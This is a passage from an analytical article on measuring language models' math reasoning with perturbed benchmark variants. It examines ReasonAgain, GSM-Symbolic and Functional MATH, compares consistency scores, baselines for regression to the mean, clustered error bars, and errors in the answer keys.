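A better program uses the overtime rate only for hours above 40 and returns $350 for 35 hours. But the variant still breaks the first condition, because Eliza's pay is now 35 times $10, which a model can calculate without knowing how to handle overtime. If the model got the original problem wrong because of the overtime, its accuracy may go up. In this problem, the number of hours has to stay above 40. With 50 hours, for example, the answer is $520 and the solver needs the same steps as before.

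Xie and colleagues' rule about positive numbers happens to catch this case, because the overtime changes from 5 hours to -5. But they report that their conversion of programs to trees does not support conditional statements, so their technique cannot handle a program with an explicit condition for overtime. Researchers can also change the required solution method on purpose, as in the 2025 benchmark MATH-Perturb, but then a wrong answer does not show that the model failed to repeat a method it had used before.

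### Which words can change

In *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can reliably make valid new versions of word problems. They argue that in natural language it is hard to determine systematically which words one can replace without changing a problem's meaning. They also object that ReasonAgain uses a language model at several steps, each of which can introduce an error.

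TF-Bench, the alternative from He and colleagues, is a set of 188 tasks in the programming language Haskell. A model sees a function's code and has to state the function's type, meaning the kinds of input it takes and the kind of output it returns. To remove the hints that ordinary words give, they replace meaningful names with codes such as T1 and f1. Haskell has exact rules for which names refer to the same thing, so software can replace all of them consistently, and a compiler can then check that the renamed task is still valid. No comparable tool exists for word problems, and TF-Bench avoids this difficulty rather than solving it, because it tests reasoning about code.

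GPT-4o performs five steps in ReasonAgain, from naming the parameters to rewriting the question. If each step went right 98 percent of the time, and the errors were independent and went unnoticed, about one variant in ten would be faulty. The two filters catch some errors in the programs, but ReasonAgain has no automatic check on the new values or the rewritten question.

Edit lists partly address the objection because they limit the changes to a few known passages, and a person can review two short edits much faster than a whole rewritten question. But a language model still chooses which passages express a quantity and how to reword them. If GPT-OSS's plan gives the new wording as "a fifth as many" but its edit contains "5 clips", the checks should detect that the planned wording is missing. If the plan itself gives "5 clips", the planned wording is present, the old phrase is gone and the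 program returns 36, so all the checks on the text could pass even though the question's answer is 35.

Unedited words can also clash with the new numbers. Vanessa's problem contains the phrase "only 24 of the carrots were good". If 32 of 33 carrots were good, "only" would sound odd, although the calculation would still work. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot guarantee that the text and the program have the same meaning, and leave a more systematic human review to future work.

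## How consistency is scored

Even when every variant is valid, the same set of answers can show a drop of 20 points under one scoring method and no drop under another. Most published results use one of four scores, or something close to one of them.

### Four scores

Suppose a test has N problems, each with an original version and k variants. For problem i, let oᵢ be 1 if the model answers the original correctly and 0 otherwise. Let vᵢ be the share of the k variants it answers correctly, and let aᵢ be 1 if it answers all of them correctly and 0 otherwise.

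| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Σ oᵢ / N |
| Variant accuracy | Σ vᵢ / N |
| Conditional variant accuracy | Σ oᵢvᵢ / Σ oᵢ |
| All-variants accuracy | Σ aᵢ / N |

Suppose a model solves Beth's original cookie problem and four of its five variants, but misses Natalia's original problem and solves two of its five variants. Its original accuracy is 50 percent and its variant accuracy is 60 percent. Its conditional variant accuracy is 80 percent, because only Beth's variants count when the model misses Natalia's original. Its all-variants accuracy is zero, because it didn't solve all five variants of either problem. Yu and colleagues report all four scores and call conditional variant accuracy "normalized accuracy."

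### What to expect without memorization

To interpret a drop, we need to know what scores a model would get if it had memorized nothing. Let p be the chance that the model solves a random version of a given problem. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* uses the same quantity, with a separate value for each combination of model and problem template. A model with a sound method can still have a p below 1, since it may add wrongly or miscopy a number. E[p] is the average of p over all the problems.

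Now assume that the original is just another version. The model has not seen it before, and its numbers are no easier than those in the variants. Assume also that, for a given problem, success on one version does not affect success on the next. Then the expected scores are as follows:

- Original accuracy and variant accuracy are both E[p], so any difference between them comes from chance.
- The model solves both the original and a given variant with probability p × p. Averaged over the problems this is E[p²], and dividing by the share of originals solved gives a conditional variant accuracy of E[p²]/E[p].
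- The model solves all k variants of a problem with probability pᵏ, so all-variants accuracy is E[pᵏ].

The second result shows that accuracy can drop from the originals to the variants even if the model is equally likely to solve both. The model scores 100 percent on the originals of the problems selected for conditional variant accuracy, because only problems whose originals it solved are selected. If p is 0.5 for some problem, that problem has an even chance of being selected, and the model will then miss half of its variants on average. The expected fall from 100 percent is 1 − E[p²]/E[p], which is zero only if the model either always solves or always misses each problem.

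Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Students picked for a top mark on one test will on average do a little worse on the next, even if they have forgotten nothing, because some of them were lucky the first time.

Regression to the mean can explain only a limited drop. The selection favors problems with a high p, so E[p²]/E[p] is never lower than E[p]. In Barker and colleagues' experiment, GPT-OSS answered 94.25 percent of 2,000 original GSM8K problems correctly. It scored 87.84 percent on the 732 surviving variants of problems it had solved, which they report as a conditional drop of 12.16 points. Regression to the mean accounts for at most 5.75 of those points if the 732 problems are about as hard as the full 2,000. Harder numbers, faulty variants or memorized answers could each explain some of the rest.

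The same calculation is less appropriate for the other two models in that experiment. Barker and colleagues also measure their drops from 100 percent, although GPT-OSS was the model that had solved all the originals of these variants. Google's Gemma 4 scored 74.18 percent on the variants, a reported drop of 25.82 points. But it had solved only 1,627 of the full 2,000 originals, so it solved at most 86 percent of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. If the surviving problems are typical of those 1,885, Gemma's accuracy fell by about 12 points at most, less than half of the reported figure.

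Researchers who want to study only the problems a model can solve can select those where it answers one variant correctly, then compare its accuracy on the originals and the remaining variants. Without memorization, both accuracies should be about E[p²]/E[p], where p is the model's probability of solving a given problem. If accuracy is still higher on the originals, lucky answers during selection don't explain the difference.

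### Two models with the same accuracy

Each problem has five variants. Model A has p = 0.8 on every problem, while Model B has p = 1 on four fifths of the problems and p = 0 on the rest. Neither model has memorized anything.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Variant accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Conditional variant accuracy | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| All-variants accuracy | 0.33 | 0.80 |

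For A, the last two values are 0.8²/0.8 and 0.8⁵. For B, squaring p or raising it to the fifth power changes nothing, because p is always 0 or 1.

Models A and B have the same first two scores, but their errors need different remedies. Model A can solve every problem but gets one version in five wrong. If its errors vary from sample to sample, a majority vote over five samples would raise its accuracy to about 94 percent. Voting would not help model B, which has no working method for a fifth of the problems.

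A third model, C, has memorized the answers to half of the originals and solves any other problem, including new versions of those originals, with probability 0.6. Its original accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, which is again 0.80, but its variant accuracy is only 0.60. Its conditional variant accuracy is also 0.60, and its all-variants accuracy is 0.08. The fall from 100 percent to conditional variant accuracy is 20 points for A and 40 for C, so someone who looked only at that fall might conclude that both models had memorized some answers. The difference between original and variant accuracy, however, is zero for A and 20 points for C.

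That difference is therefore the one to use when looking for memorization, although harder variants would also produce it. It does not show how the failures are spread over the problems, and a loss on some problems can cancel a gain on others. Comparing conditional variant accuracy with variant accuracy gives some information about the spread. If the two are equal, as for A, the failures are spread evenly, and if conditional variant accuracy is much higher, they are concentrated in certain problems. Conditional variant accuracy is a poor score for ranking models, because each model is tested on a different selection of problems.

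All-variants accuracy is the most useful of the four measures for finding out how many kinds of problem a model handles reliably. It is also the most sensitive to faulty variants. If one variant in ten, at random, has a wrong gold answer, a perfect model will have a variant accuracy of 90 percent but an all-variants accuracy of only 59 percent.

Real models seem to fall somewhere between A and B. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) tests a Qwen model on six rewrites of each question. Of 399 questions the model had answered correctly in their original form, it missed 93 in at least one rewrite, but only one in all six. In a sample of 84 of these questions, it missed 9.5 percent of the rewrites. If every question had the same 9.5 percent chance of a miss on each rewrite, the model should have missed about 45 percent of the questions at least once. The actual share was 23 percent,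 so the misses were concentrated in some of the questions.

GSM-Symbolic supports the same conclusion. Llama 3 8B scored from roughly 69 to 81 percent on its 50 sets of variants, which all use the same 100 problem templates. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated such variation as noteworthy, but an article in ICLR Blogposts argues that it should be expected from a model that sometimes makes arithmetic errors. The range is smaller than it would be for a model like A. If a model had a 75 percent chance of solving every problem, its best and worst scores on 50 sets would typically be almost 20 points apart. The article suggests that the range is likely smaller because the chance of success differs between templates.

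### Functional MATH and the reasoning gap

Functional MATH was an early benchmark that gave credit for a problem only if the model solved every version of it. *VAR-MATH* later used the same rule for competition problems. To build Functional MATH, Srivastava, Annarose M B and colleagues rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 MATH test problems by hand as code (*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, 2024). Each problem became three functions: `inputs` draws random values, `problem` writes them into the question, and `solution` computes the answer.

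One problem is to find the probability that the two E's are not next to each other when the letters of SIXTEEN are arranged at random. The answer is 5/7. In the coded version, `inputs` generates a string of letters with two E's, and `solution` returns the length minus 2, divided by the length. GPT-4 solved the original and one of three variants.

Running all the programs once produces a snapshot, a copy of the benchmark with one new variant of each problem. The random values depend on the name of a month, so the October 2023 snapshot is the same for everyone. Srivastava and colleagues released snapshots for October, November and December 2023 but kept the programs private.

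They define functional accuracy as the share of problems that a model solves in the original version and in every snapshot. This is all-variants accuracy with the original included, so without memorization its expected value for k snapshots is E[pᵏ⁺¹]. A problem that a model misses in its original form cannot count toward the model's functional accuracy, so they coded only the part of MATH needed to cover the problems that their 13 models had solved.

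The reasoning gap is the relative decrease from original accuracy to functional accuracy:

reasoning gap = (original accuracy − functional accuracy) / original accuracy

GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the 5,000 original problems (25.98 percent), and 541 of those (10.82 percent of the 5,000) also counted toward functional accuracy. The two accuracies differ by about 15 percentage points. The reasoning gap is larger, at 58.35 percent, because it is the share of solved problems that did not count toward functional accuracy, in this case 758 of 1,299. Srivastava and colleagues interpret a gap of 0 percent as true reasoning and a gap of 100 percent as full memorization.

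| Model | Reasoning gap (percent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.35 |
| OpenAI gpt3 | 63.03 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 64.66 |
| StripedHyena-Hessian-7B | 66.29 |
| Llama-2-70B | 66.30 |
| Claude 2.1 | 67.17 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 68.42 |
| WizardCoder-Python-34B | 68.65 |
| Yi-34B | 68.66 |
| Qwen-7B | 69.19 |
| StripedHyena-Nous-7B | 72.04 |
| Mistral medium | 74.34 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 80.31 |

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The open models solved between 1.86 and 12.28 percent of the original problems, and the prompts did not ask for a chain of thought. Srivastava and colleagues expected better prompting to narrow the gaps. They also note that Claude 2.1 and the Mistral models tended to write out steps anyway, which the grading software handled badly, so part of the gap for these models may be due to formatting. LLM Stats' *FunctionalMATH*, a later leaderboard with only two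 models, lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 64.6 percent, though this may not be functional accuracy as originally defined.

GPT-4's gap is too small in one respect, because it counts problems that never changed. Srivastava and colleagues could not vary some problems, for instance because they were already in symbolic form, and left these the same in every snapshot. The unchanged problems make up 239 of the 541 that GPT-4 solved in every version. Of the 1,060 problems with real variants that GPT-4 solved, it solved 302 in every version, a gap of 71.5 percent.

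A gap of this size is still not a measure of memorization. Adding a snapshot can turn a success into a failure but never the reverse, so it can only lower functional accuracy and widen the gap. Without memorization, the expected gap with k snapshots is 1 − E[pᵏ⁺¹]/E[p]. For Model A this is 20 percent with one snapshot, 36 percent with two, 49 percent with three and 89 percent with ten, while Model B's gap stays at zero. Model A's gap approaches 100 percent as snapshots are added, even though the model has memorized nothing.

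Srivastava and colleagues checked how the number of snapshots affects their results. The gap was close to its final value with one snapshot, rose slightly with two and then hardly changed, so the tested models did not behave like Model A. Models that solved an original problem often failed its version in the first snapshot, but when they solved that version, they usually solved the others too. Either memorized answers or variants much harder than the originals would produce this pattern.

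Some variants were much harder than the originals. One original problem is to find the probability that the product of two spinners' results is a two-digit even number. The first spinner has four sections labeled 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the second has five labeled 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The published program for this problem can change the two-digit products to ten-digit ones, which requires multiplying five-digit numbers. It can also add extra numbers to the first spinner without changing the stated number of sections from four. GPT-4 responded to all three variants with "NO SOLUTION", the reply it had been told to give if it didn't know the answer. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that its correct answer to the original was spurious. But a model with a good method for the original could fail these variants, especially if it didn't write out any steps.

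They also found that the gap grows as problems get harder, and suggest that models rely more on memorization for hard problems. The baseline predicts the same increase without any memorization. If p is the same for all problems at a given difficulty level, the gap with three snapshots is 1 − p³, which is 27 percent for p = 0.9 and 88 percent for p = 0.5.

Their argument is stronger for the problems that a model passes, because a model is very unlikely to solve the original and three snapshots by accident. GPT-4 solved 302 problems in all four versions, which is good evidence that it had a working method for most of them.

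### Repeated runs, results per problem and intervals

Many experiments run the model once on each original problem and several times on its variants. The single run limits how precisely they can measure the drop in accuracy. With 100 problems and five variants each, Model A's original accuracy will differ by chance from its variant accuracy by up to about 9 points in 95 percent of experiments. Using 50 variants instead of five reduces that range only to about 8 points, because the uncertainty about the originals remains.

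A report should therefore include repeated runs on the original questions. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* criticizes the common practice of treating language models as deterministic, when both sampling and hardware make their output vary. In *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), 26 models answered every statistics question 30 times as originally written and 30 times with added context that should not matter. The difference in the number of correct answers was centered near zero for every model, as the baseline predicts for a harmless change. If sampling were the only source of Model A's errors, running the original questions 30 times would reduce its chance difference from 9 points to about 4.

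Only a larger number of different problems can average out luck that comes from a question's numbers or wording, because repeated runs all use the same question. If 48 happens to be an easy number to halve, it will be easy in all 30 runs. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) reworded each benchmark question 20 times and ran seven small models 20 times on every version. The expected deviation in accuracy on a new wording was 10 to 50 points, depending on the model and the benchmark.

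Papers should release the results for each problem as well as the averages. Without them, other researchers cannot calculate conditional or all-variants accuracy, or check whether a few faulty programs caused most of the drop. ICLR Blogposts had to analyze GSM-Symbolic as if a model were equally likely to answer every template correctly, because the results for each template were missing.

Results per problem are also necessary for a correct confidence interval. Suppose Model B answers five variants of each of 100 problems. Treating these as 500 independent answers gives a variant accuracy of 80 percent, plus or minus 3.5 points. But B solves either all five variants of a problem or none, so the extra four add no information about how many problems it can solve. The correct interval is plus or minus 7.8 points. In general, the variance of variant accuracy is

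(Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/k) / N

where Var(p) is the variance of p between problems. More variants reduce only the second term, while more problems reduce both.

The usual solution is to treat all versions of one problem as a cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for evaluations whose questions are sampled from a larger population. Anthropic, where Miller works, recommends clustering whenever questions come in related groups, and reports that clustered standard errors on popular benchmarks can be more than three times as large as naive ones. If every problem has the same number of variants, one averages the results within each problem and computes the standard error from the N averages. For an accuracy drop, one takes the difference between the original and the variants for each problem before averaging.

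Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, use a more elaborate version of this for GSM-Symbolic. Their statistical model gives each template its own baseline difficulty and estimates how much being a variant changes the odds of a correct answer. To estimate the uncertainty, they resample the templates with replacement and refit the statistical model 2,000 times. All versions of a template enter or leave the sample together, so 50 variants of one problem aren't counted as 50 separate problems.

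Having few problems also makes the uncertainty in a score harder to estimate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* finds that standard confidence intervals, which assume that averages follow a bell curve, usually understate the uncertainty on small benchmarks by a wide margin. A benchmark with many variants is still small if they come from few problems. ReasonAgain's MATH variants, for example, come from only 268.

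## What the ReasonAgain experiment found

Yu and colleagues tested four models from 2024. GPT-4o and the slightly older GPT-4-Turbo came from OpenAI. Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, and Qwen2.5-7B, from Alibaba, are small open-weight models. Each model answered the original problems and five variants of each, with three kinds of prompt:

- The direct prompt asks for the answer alone, without units or other words, and gives no examples.
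- The chain-of-thought prompt starts with eight worked examples that show their steps. The model answers once, at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from its output.
- The majority-vote prompt combines the same eight examples with self-consistency, using five samples per question.

The grading software finds the final answer in the output, rounds both it and the gold answer, and gives credit if the two are equal. Rounding prevents a model from losing credit for answering 33.33 instead of 33.333, but Yu and colleagues don't say how many decimal places they keep. If they round to whole numbers, a model that answers 0.9 gets credit when the gold answer is 0.6. This would matter mainly for MATH, where many answers are probabilities or fractions.

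### Lower scores for every model

| Model | Prompt | GSM8K originals | GSM8K variants | MATH originals | MATH variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct | 21.59 | 7.05 | 20.88 | 14.30 |
| | Chain of thought | 88.26 | 69.62 | 71.49 | 44.02 |
| | Majority vote | 85.75 | 68.01 | 69.48 | 43.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Direct | 38.44 | 22.20 | 35.34 | 19.52 |
| | Chain of thought | 60.04 | 49.48 | 38.96 | 25.30 |
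| | Majority vote | 68.39 | 56.09 | 40.56 | 26.43 |
| GPT-4o | Direct | 66.57 | 52.93 | 57.83 | 37.27 |
| | Chain of thought | 93.73 | 75.68 | 84.34 | 50.76 |
| | Majority vote | 94.44 | 74.87 | 82.33 | 50.36 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Direct | 45.43 | 35.04 | 47.39 | 31.16 |
| | Chain of thought | 54.75 | 43.49 | 36.14 | 28.19 |
| | Majority vote | 51.52 | 40.95 | 55.02 | 37.59 |

Accuracy is lower on the variants in all 24 comparisons. With chain of thought, GPT-4o's accuracy falls by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by almost 34 on MATH, the largest drop. On variants of problems whose original it solved, its accuracy is 79.52 percent for GSM8K and 55.62 percent for MATH. It solves all five variants of a problem 58.80 percent of the time on GSM8K and 34.29 percent of the time on MATH.

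Writing out the steps usually raises accuracy on both the originals and the variants, but accuracy still drops from the originals to the variants. On GSM8K, GPT-4o loses 14 points when it answers directly and 18 with chain of thought, about a fifth of its original accuracy in both cases. Qwen2.5-7B is a partial exception, since its drop on GSM8K shrinks from 16 points to 11 even though its original accuracy rises by more than 20 points.

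Majority voting doesn't remove the drop either. With five votes, GPT-4o's accuracy on the GSM8K variants fell slightly, from 75.68 to 74.87 percent. If its errors varied at random from sample to sample, voting should have raised accuracy well above 75.68 percent, so most of its misses must recur when it tries again. A wrong method or a calculation too hard for the model would have this effect. So would a wrong gold answer, because the model can give the correct answer five times and still get no credit.

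### How many problems the scores cover

Five variants for each of the 268 MATH problems would make 1,340 variants, but the reported total is 1,072. The published percentages don't match either total, so they must have been calculated from a different one.

The reported accuracies imply that the drop on MATH comes from 249 problems, an even smaller set than the 268 the paper states. GPT-4o's 84.34 percent on the MATH originals is 210 correct answers out of 249. With 268 problems, 226 correct answers would give 84.33 percent and 227 would give 84.70. All twelve original accuracies on MATH fit 249 problems, and all twelve variant accuracies fit 1,245 variants, five for each problem. On GSM8K, ten of the twelve original accuracies fit 1,116 problems, five fewer than the 1,121 in the description. Yu and colleagues may have dropped a few more problems before the final runs, perhaps because GPT-4o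 failed to write usable variants for them. This makes little difference to the results.

The last score, headed "% of Correct", covers only the problems whose original the model solved. The caption suggests that it is all-variants accuracy, the share of all problems on which a model solves every variant. But GPT-4o's 34.29 percent on MATH is 72 out of 210, and 210 is the number of MATH problems whose original it solved. It solved too few variants of the other 39 problems to have solved all five on more than nine of them, so its all-variants accuracy on the full set is between 29 and 33 percent. On GSM8K, the same calculation gives 55 or 56 percent instead of 58.80.

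The source of the GSM8K problems matters more. At least a third of the sample must come from the training split, and the file names in the code suggest that all of it does. The user xdyu, presumably the paper's first author, Xiaodong Yu, posted GSM8K data files with "gsm8k_train" in their names in *reasoning_eval* on the code-sharing site Hugging Face. Researchers measuring a model normally sample from the test split, as *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) does for its experiments with altered prompts.

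If the four models had been trained on these problems, their original accuracy could be higher than on unfamiliar problems of the same difficulty, and part of the drop would come from that familiarity. That would still be a good reason to distrust the original scores as a measure of reasoning, but it would not show that any developer had trained on test questions.

### Errors in the answer key

Yu and colleagues drew 100 cases at random from each benchmark and asked three human experts to read the code and check the gold answers of the variants. The experts found errors in 8 of the GSM8K cases and 17 of the MATH cases. Most of these errors occurred because either a parameter that should be positive had become negative or the program did not capture the reasoning that the problem requires.

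The paper's limitations include errors in the programs, the limited range of problems that GPT-4o could write programs for, and the restriction to math questions. Yu and colleagues argue that the program errors do not change their conclusion, because the models score far below the highest scores possible despite those errors. A perfect model could score about 92 percent on the GSM8K variants and 83 percent on the MATH variants, while GPT-4o scored 75.68 and 50.76 percent.

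This comparison is too generous to the conclusion, because GPT-4o did not solve all the originals either. Suppose it is just as good at the variants as at the originals, and a share e of the variants have wrong gold answers. Its expected variant accuracy is then

original accuracy × (1 − e)

With e = 0.08, GPT-4o should score about 86 percent on the GSM8K variants, since 93.73 × 0.92 is 86.2. With e = 0.17, it should score about 70 percent on the MATH variants. Its actual scores are about 10.5 and 19 points below these. Errors in the answer key could therefore account for roughly two fifths of each reported drop, but the reply is correct that they don't account for all of it. A drop also remains in each of the other 22 comparisons, though it is less than 2 points for GPT-4-Turbo with chain of thought on MATH.

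The correction assumes that the experts' 8 and 17 percent are also the shares of variants with wrong gold answers, but the paper does not make clear whether they are. Its introduction applies the percentages to programs, the section on the audit applies them to cases, and elsewhere the paper uses "cases" for both the 1,121 problems and the 5,605 variants. If a case is a problem with five variants, the experts might have counted the whole case as faulty because of a single negative number in one variant. The share of wrong gold answers would then be smaller, and more of the drop would remain after the correction.

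A negative parameter also doesn't always cause the model to be marked wrong. If Natalia sells −30 clips in April and half as many in May, the program returns −45, and a model that follows the calculation will get the same answer. However, the experts may have missed some errors. Yu and colleagues told them to understand the code and check the gold answers, but do not mention a separate check that each rewritten question still contained every condition of the original.

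A sample of 100 is also small. The 95 percent interval for the error rate is about 4 to 15 percent on GSM8K and about 11 to 26 percent on MATH. If the true error rates were at the top of these ranges, GPT-4o's remaining drop would be about 4 points on GSM8K and 12 on MATH. If they were at the bottom, it would be about 14 and 24 points. To explain the whole drop, the answer key would have to be wrong for 19 percent of the GSM8K variants and 40 percent of the MATH variants, more than twice the error rates the experts found.

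GPT-4o wrote the programs, so whenever it misses a variant, its answer disagrees with the output of its own code. This happened for 49 percent of the MATH variants. If the 17 percent fault rate found by the experts applies to variants, and every faulty variant counted as a miss, then the code's answer was wrong in about a third of these disagreements. The proportion is nearly the same on GSM8K, where the two rates are 24 percent missed and 8 percent faulty. An audit of only the missed variants, like the one by Xie and colleagues, would have measured this proportion directly.

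### Misses that fall on the same problems

GPT-4o with chain of thought solved the originals of 1,046 GSM8K problems and 79.52 percent of their variants. If every variant had the same 79.52 percent chance of success, independently of the others, GPT-4o would solve all five variants for 0.7952⁵, or 32 percent, of these problems. It did so for 58.80 percent. On MATH, the same calculation predicts 5 percent, and the reported figure is 34.29. (The comparison works because both reported scores cover only problems whose original GPT-4o solved.)

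The misses are therefore concentrated in certain problems. The 1,071 variants that GPT-4o missed come from only 431 of these GSM8K problems, about two and a half per problem. If the misses were independent, they would have been spread across about 713 problems, about one and a half per problem.

Clusters of misses could mean that GPT-4o has no working method for some problems and solved their originals from memory or by luck. A wrong program, such as `april + 24` for Natalia's problem, would also produce them.

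The audit allows a rough estimate of how much of the clustering could come from wrong programs. Suppose that 8 percent of the GSM8K problems have a program that spoils all five variants, and that GPT-4o's errors on variants of the other problems are independent of each other. To reach 79.52 percent overall, GPT-4o would have to solve 86 percent of the variants of those other problems. It would then solve all five variants for 44 percent of all the problems, closer to the actual 58.80 percent but still well below it. On MATH, with 17 percent of the programs wrong, the prediction rises from 5 to 11 percent, still far below the actual 34.29 percent.

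So at the audit's error rates, GPT-4o's success must also depend on the problem in some other way. Some problems may be harder for it than others, so that solving the original once is weak evidence that it has a reliable method. All the variants of a problem may also have larger or more awkward numbers. The averages in the paper are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

The answers to individual variants could help separate model errors from faulty variants. If several models give the same answer to a variant and it differs from the gold answer, the program or the rewritten question is probably wrong. If the models' answers differ from one another, the models are more likely to be wrong. One file that xdyu posted appears from its name to contain chain-of-thought answers to the GSM8K variants, so this check may be possible for at least one model.

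### Scores that look wrong

GPT-4-Turbo's original accuracy on GSM8K with chain of thought, 54.75 percent, looks too low. It is 33 points below that of Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, and below the 65.6 percent that Codex reached with chain of thought in the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues. The problems in ReasonAgain are also probably easier than average, because GPT-4o had to be able to program them. Qwen2.5-7B's 60.04 percent looks too low for the same reasons.

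Another oddity in the MATH scores is that GPT-4-Turbo falls from 47.39 to 36.14 percent when it writes out its steps, while the other three models improve. Majority voting over five attempts then raises GPT-4-Turbo's score to 55.02 percent, a gain of about 19 points, but changes the other models' scores by at most 2 points. If the main difficulty is the mathematics, five attempts should not help one model so much more than the rest.

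The most likely explanation is that the grading software often failed to find GPT-4-Turbo's answer. Yu and colleagues read answers according to the format of the worked examples, so a model that solved the problem but worded its final summary differently, or put the result in a box, could get no credit. Other evaluations guard against this. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses a version of GSM8K with better rules for finding answers, and scores outputs with both a strict and a flexible rule. A large difference between the two scores would show that a model loses points because of formatting.

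Answers that the software cannot read can shrink the measured drop between originals and variants, and they can also lower conditional variant accuracy. Suppose the software reads only a random 60 percent of a model's answers. A model that solves every problem would score 60 percent on both the originals and the variants, with no drop. Its conditional variant accuracy would also be 60 percent, which looks like a fall of 40 points from 100. If the model's true accuracy fell by 20 points on the variants, the measured drop would be only 12 points. GPT-4-Turbo's drop in the table may therefore be too small, while its conditional variant accuracy makes it look less consistent than it is.

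According to the paper's introduction, GPT-4-Turbo fails more than half of the variants of questions it can answer. That is true only for direct answers on MATH, where it missed 54 percent of the variants. With chain of thought, it missed 38 percent on MATH and 30 percent on GSM8K, and unreadable answers could account for many of those misses.

One row of the results is arithmetically impossible. The paper reports that Llama 3.1 8B, answering GSM8K directly, solves 21.59 percent of the originals and has a conditional variant accuracy of 34.27 percent. Its correct answers to variants of the problems it solved would then make up 0.2159 × 0.3427, or 7.40 percent, of all variants (about 413 answers). But the reported accuracy on all variants is only 7.05 percent (about 393 answers). One number may be a misprint, or the two scores may come from different runs.

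The paper's text also overstates its results in places. It describes the drops with chain of thought or voting as 10 to 20 points, which fits GSM8K, but on MATH they range from 8 to 34. It concludes that models "only truly understand at most half of the questions", but the column behind this claim includes higher figures on GSM8K, with 58.80 and 55.12 percent for GPT-4o and 50.09 percent for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4o with chain of thought solved every variant for at least 55 percent of all 1,116 problems, even though that total includes problems whose original version it got wrong.

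Missing one of a problem's five variants does not show that a model lacks understanding, because the miss could come from a calculation error or a wrong answer in the key. If the key were wrong for 8 percent of the variants, scattered at random, a model with perfect understanding would be marked correct on all five variants for only 66 percent of the problems.

### The part of the drop that remains

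The chain-of-thought results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B are the most trustworthy. Their original accuracies are plausible, writing out the steps helps both models, and their scores are consistent with one another. Using the audit's error rates as before, the drops are:

| Model | Benchmark | Reported drop | Part due to wrong gold answers | Remaining drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 18.1 | 7.5 | 10.6 |
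| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 18.6 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o | MATH | 33.6 | 14.3 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 27.5 | 12.2 | 15.3 |

Values are in percentage points, and small discrepancies are due to rounding. Both models do worse on the variants of both benchmarks, even after a correction that may be too large. The results are not enough to tell which model is more robust, because the remaining drops on GSM8K differ by only 1 point, and the 4-point difference on MATH comes from just 249 problems, which GPT-4o itself had converted into programs.

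Yu and colleagues did not compare the size of the old and new numbers or repeat the test with numbers of similar size, so harder numbers may still explain part of the remaining drop.

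## Whether the drop comes from harder numbers or from chance

A model can score lower on variants because their numbers are harder to calculate with, or because it did well on the originals by chance. Researchers have debated both explanations mainly in relation to *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in the same month as ReasonAgain. *GSM-Symbolic* also changed the numbers in GSM8K problems, but it used handmade templates and tested 25 models.

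### The GSM-Symbolic experiment

Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 problems at random from the GSM8K test split. In each problem, they marked the names and numbers that could change, set a range for each of those numbers, and added conditions, such as that a division must give a whole number.

In one problem, a woman gets out toys for her nephew: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, and the task is to find how many balls came in the tube, which is 14. One variant has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in total, so its answer is 90.

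The team checked its templates more thoroughly than Yu and colleagues checked their programs. It used software to confirm that the original numbers met the conditions and led to the original answer. People then read ten variants of every template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

Each template produced 50 variants, which gave 50 test sets of 100 questions. The models saw eight worked examples and wrote out a chain of thought. Of the 25 models, 22 had a lower average score on the variants than on the 100 original questions.

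| Model | Originals | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B, tuned | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1, tuned | 42.0 | 30.5 |

("Tuned" marks a version that its developer trained further to follow instructions.)

In a second comparison, the team changed only the names, only the numbers, or both. Accuracy stayed close to the original with new names, fell with new numbers, and fell further when both changed. Scores still varied somewhat when only the names changed, which the team calls striking because a new name would not affect a child who understood the problems.

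Based on these and other results, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that current models cannot reason logically and instead replicate solution steps from their training data. They also suggest that contamination may have raised the scores on the original problems.

Some of the published scores look like copying errors. The plain and tuned versions of Gemma 7B solved 50 and 33 percent of the original problems, respectively, yet they have the same accuracy on the variants (25.6 percent) and the same standard deviation across the 50 sets (3.25 points). The two versions of Llama 3 8B also match each other on both measures. Different models would almost never agree this closely, so the tuned models' results were probably copied into the plain models' rows. The two suspect rows contain the largest drop in the experiment (24.4 points, for Gemma 7B) and the largest gain (13.6 points, for Llama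 3 8B).

### Chance

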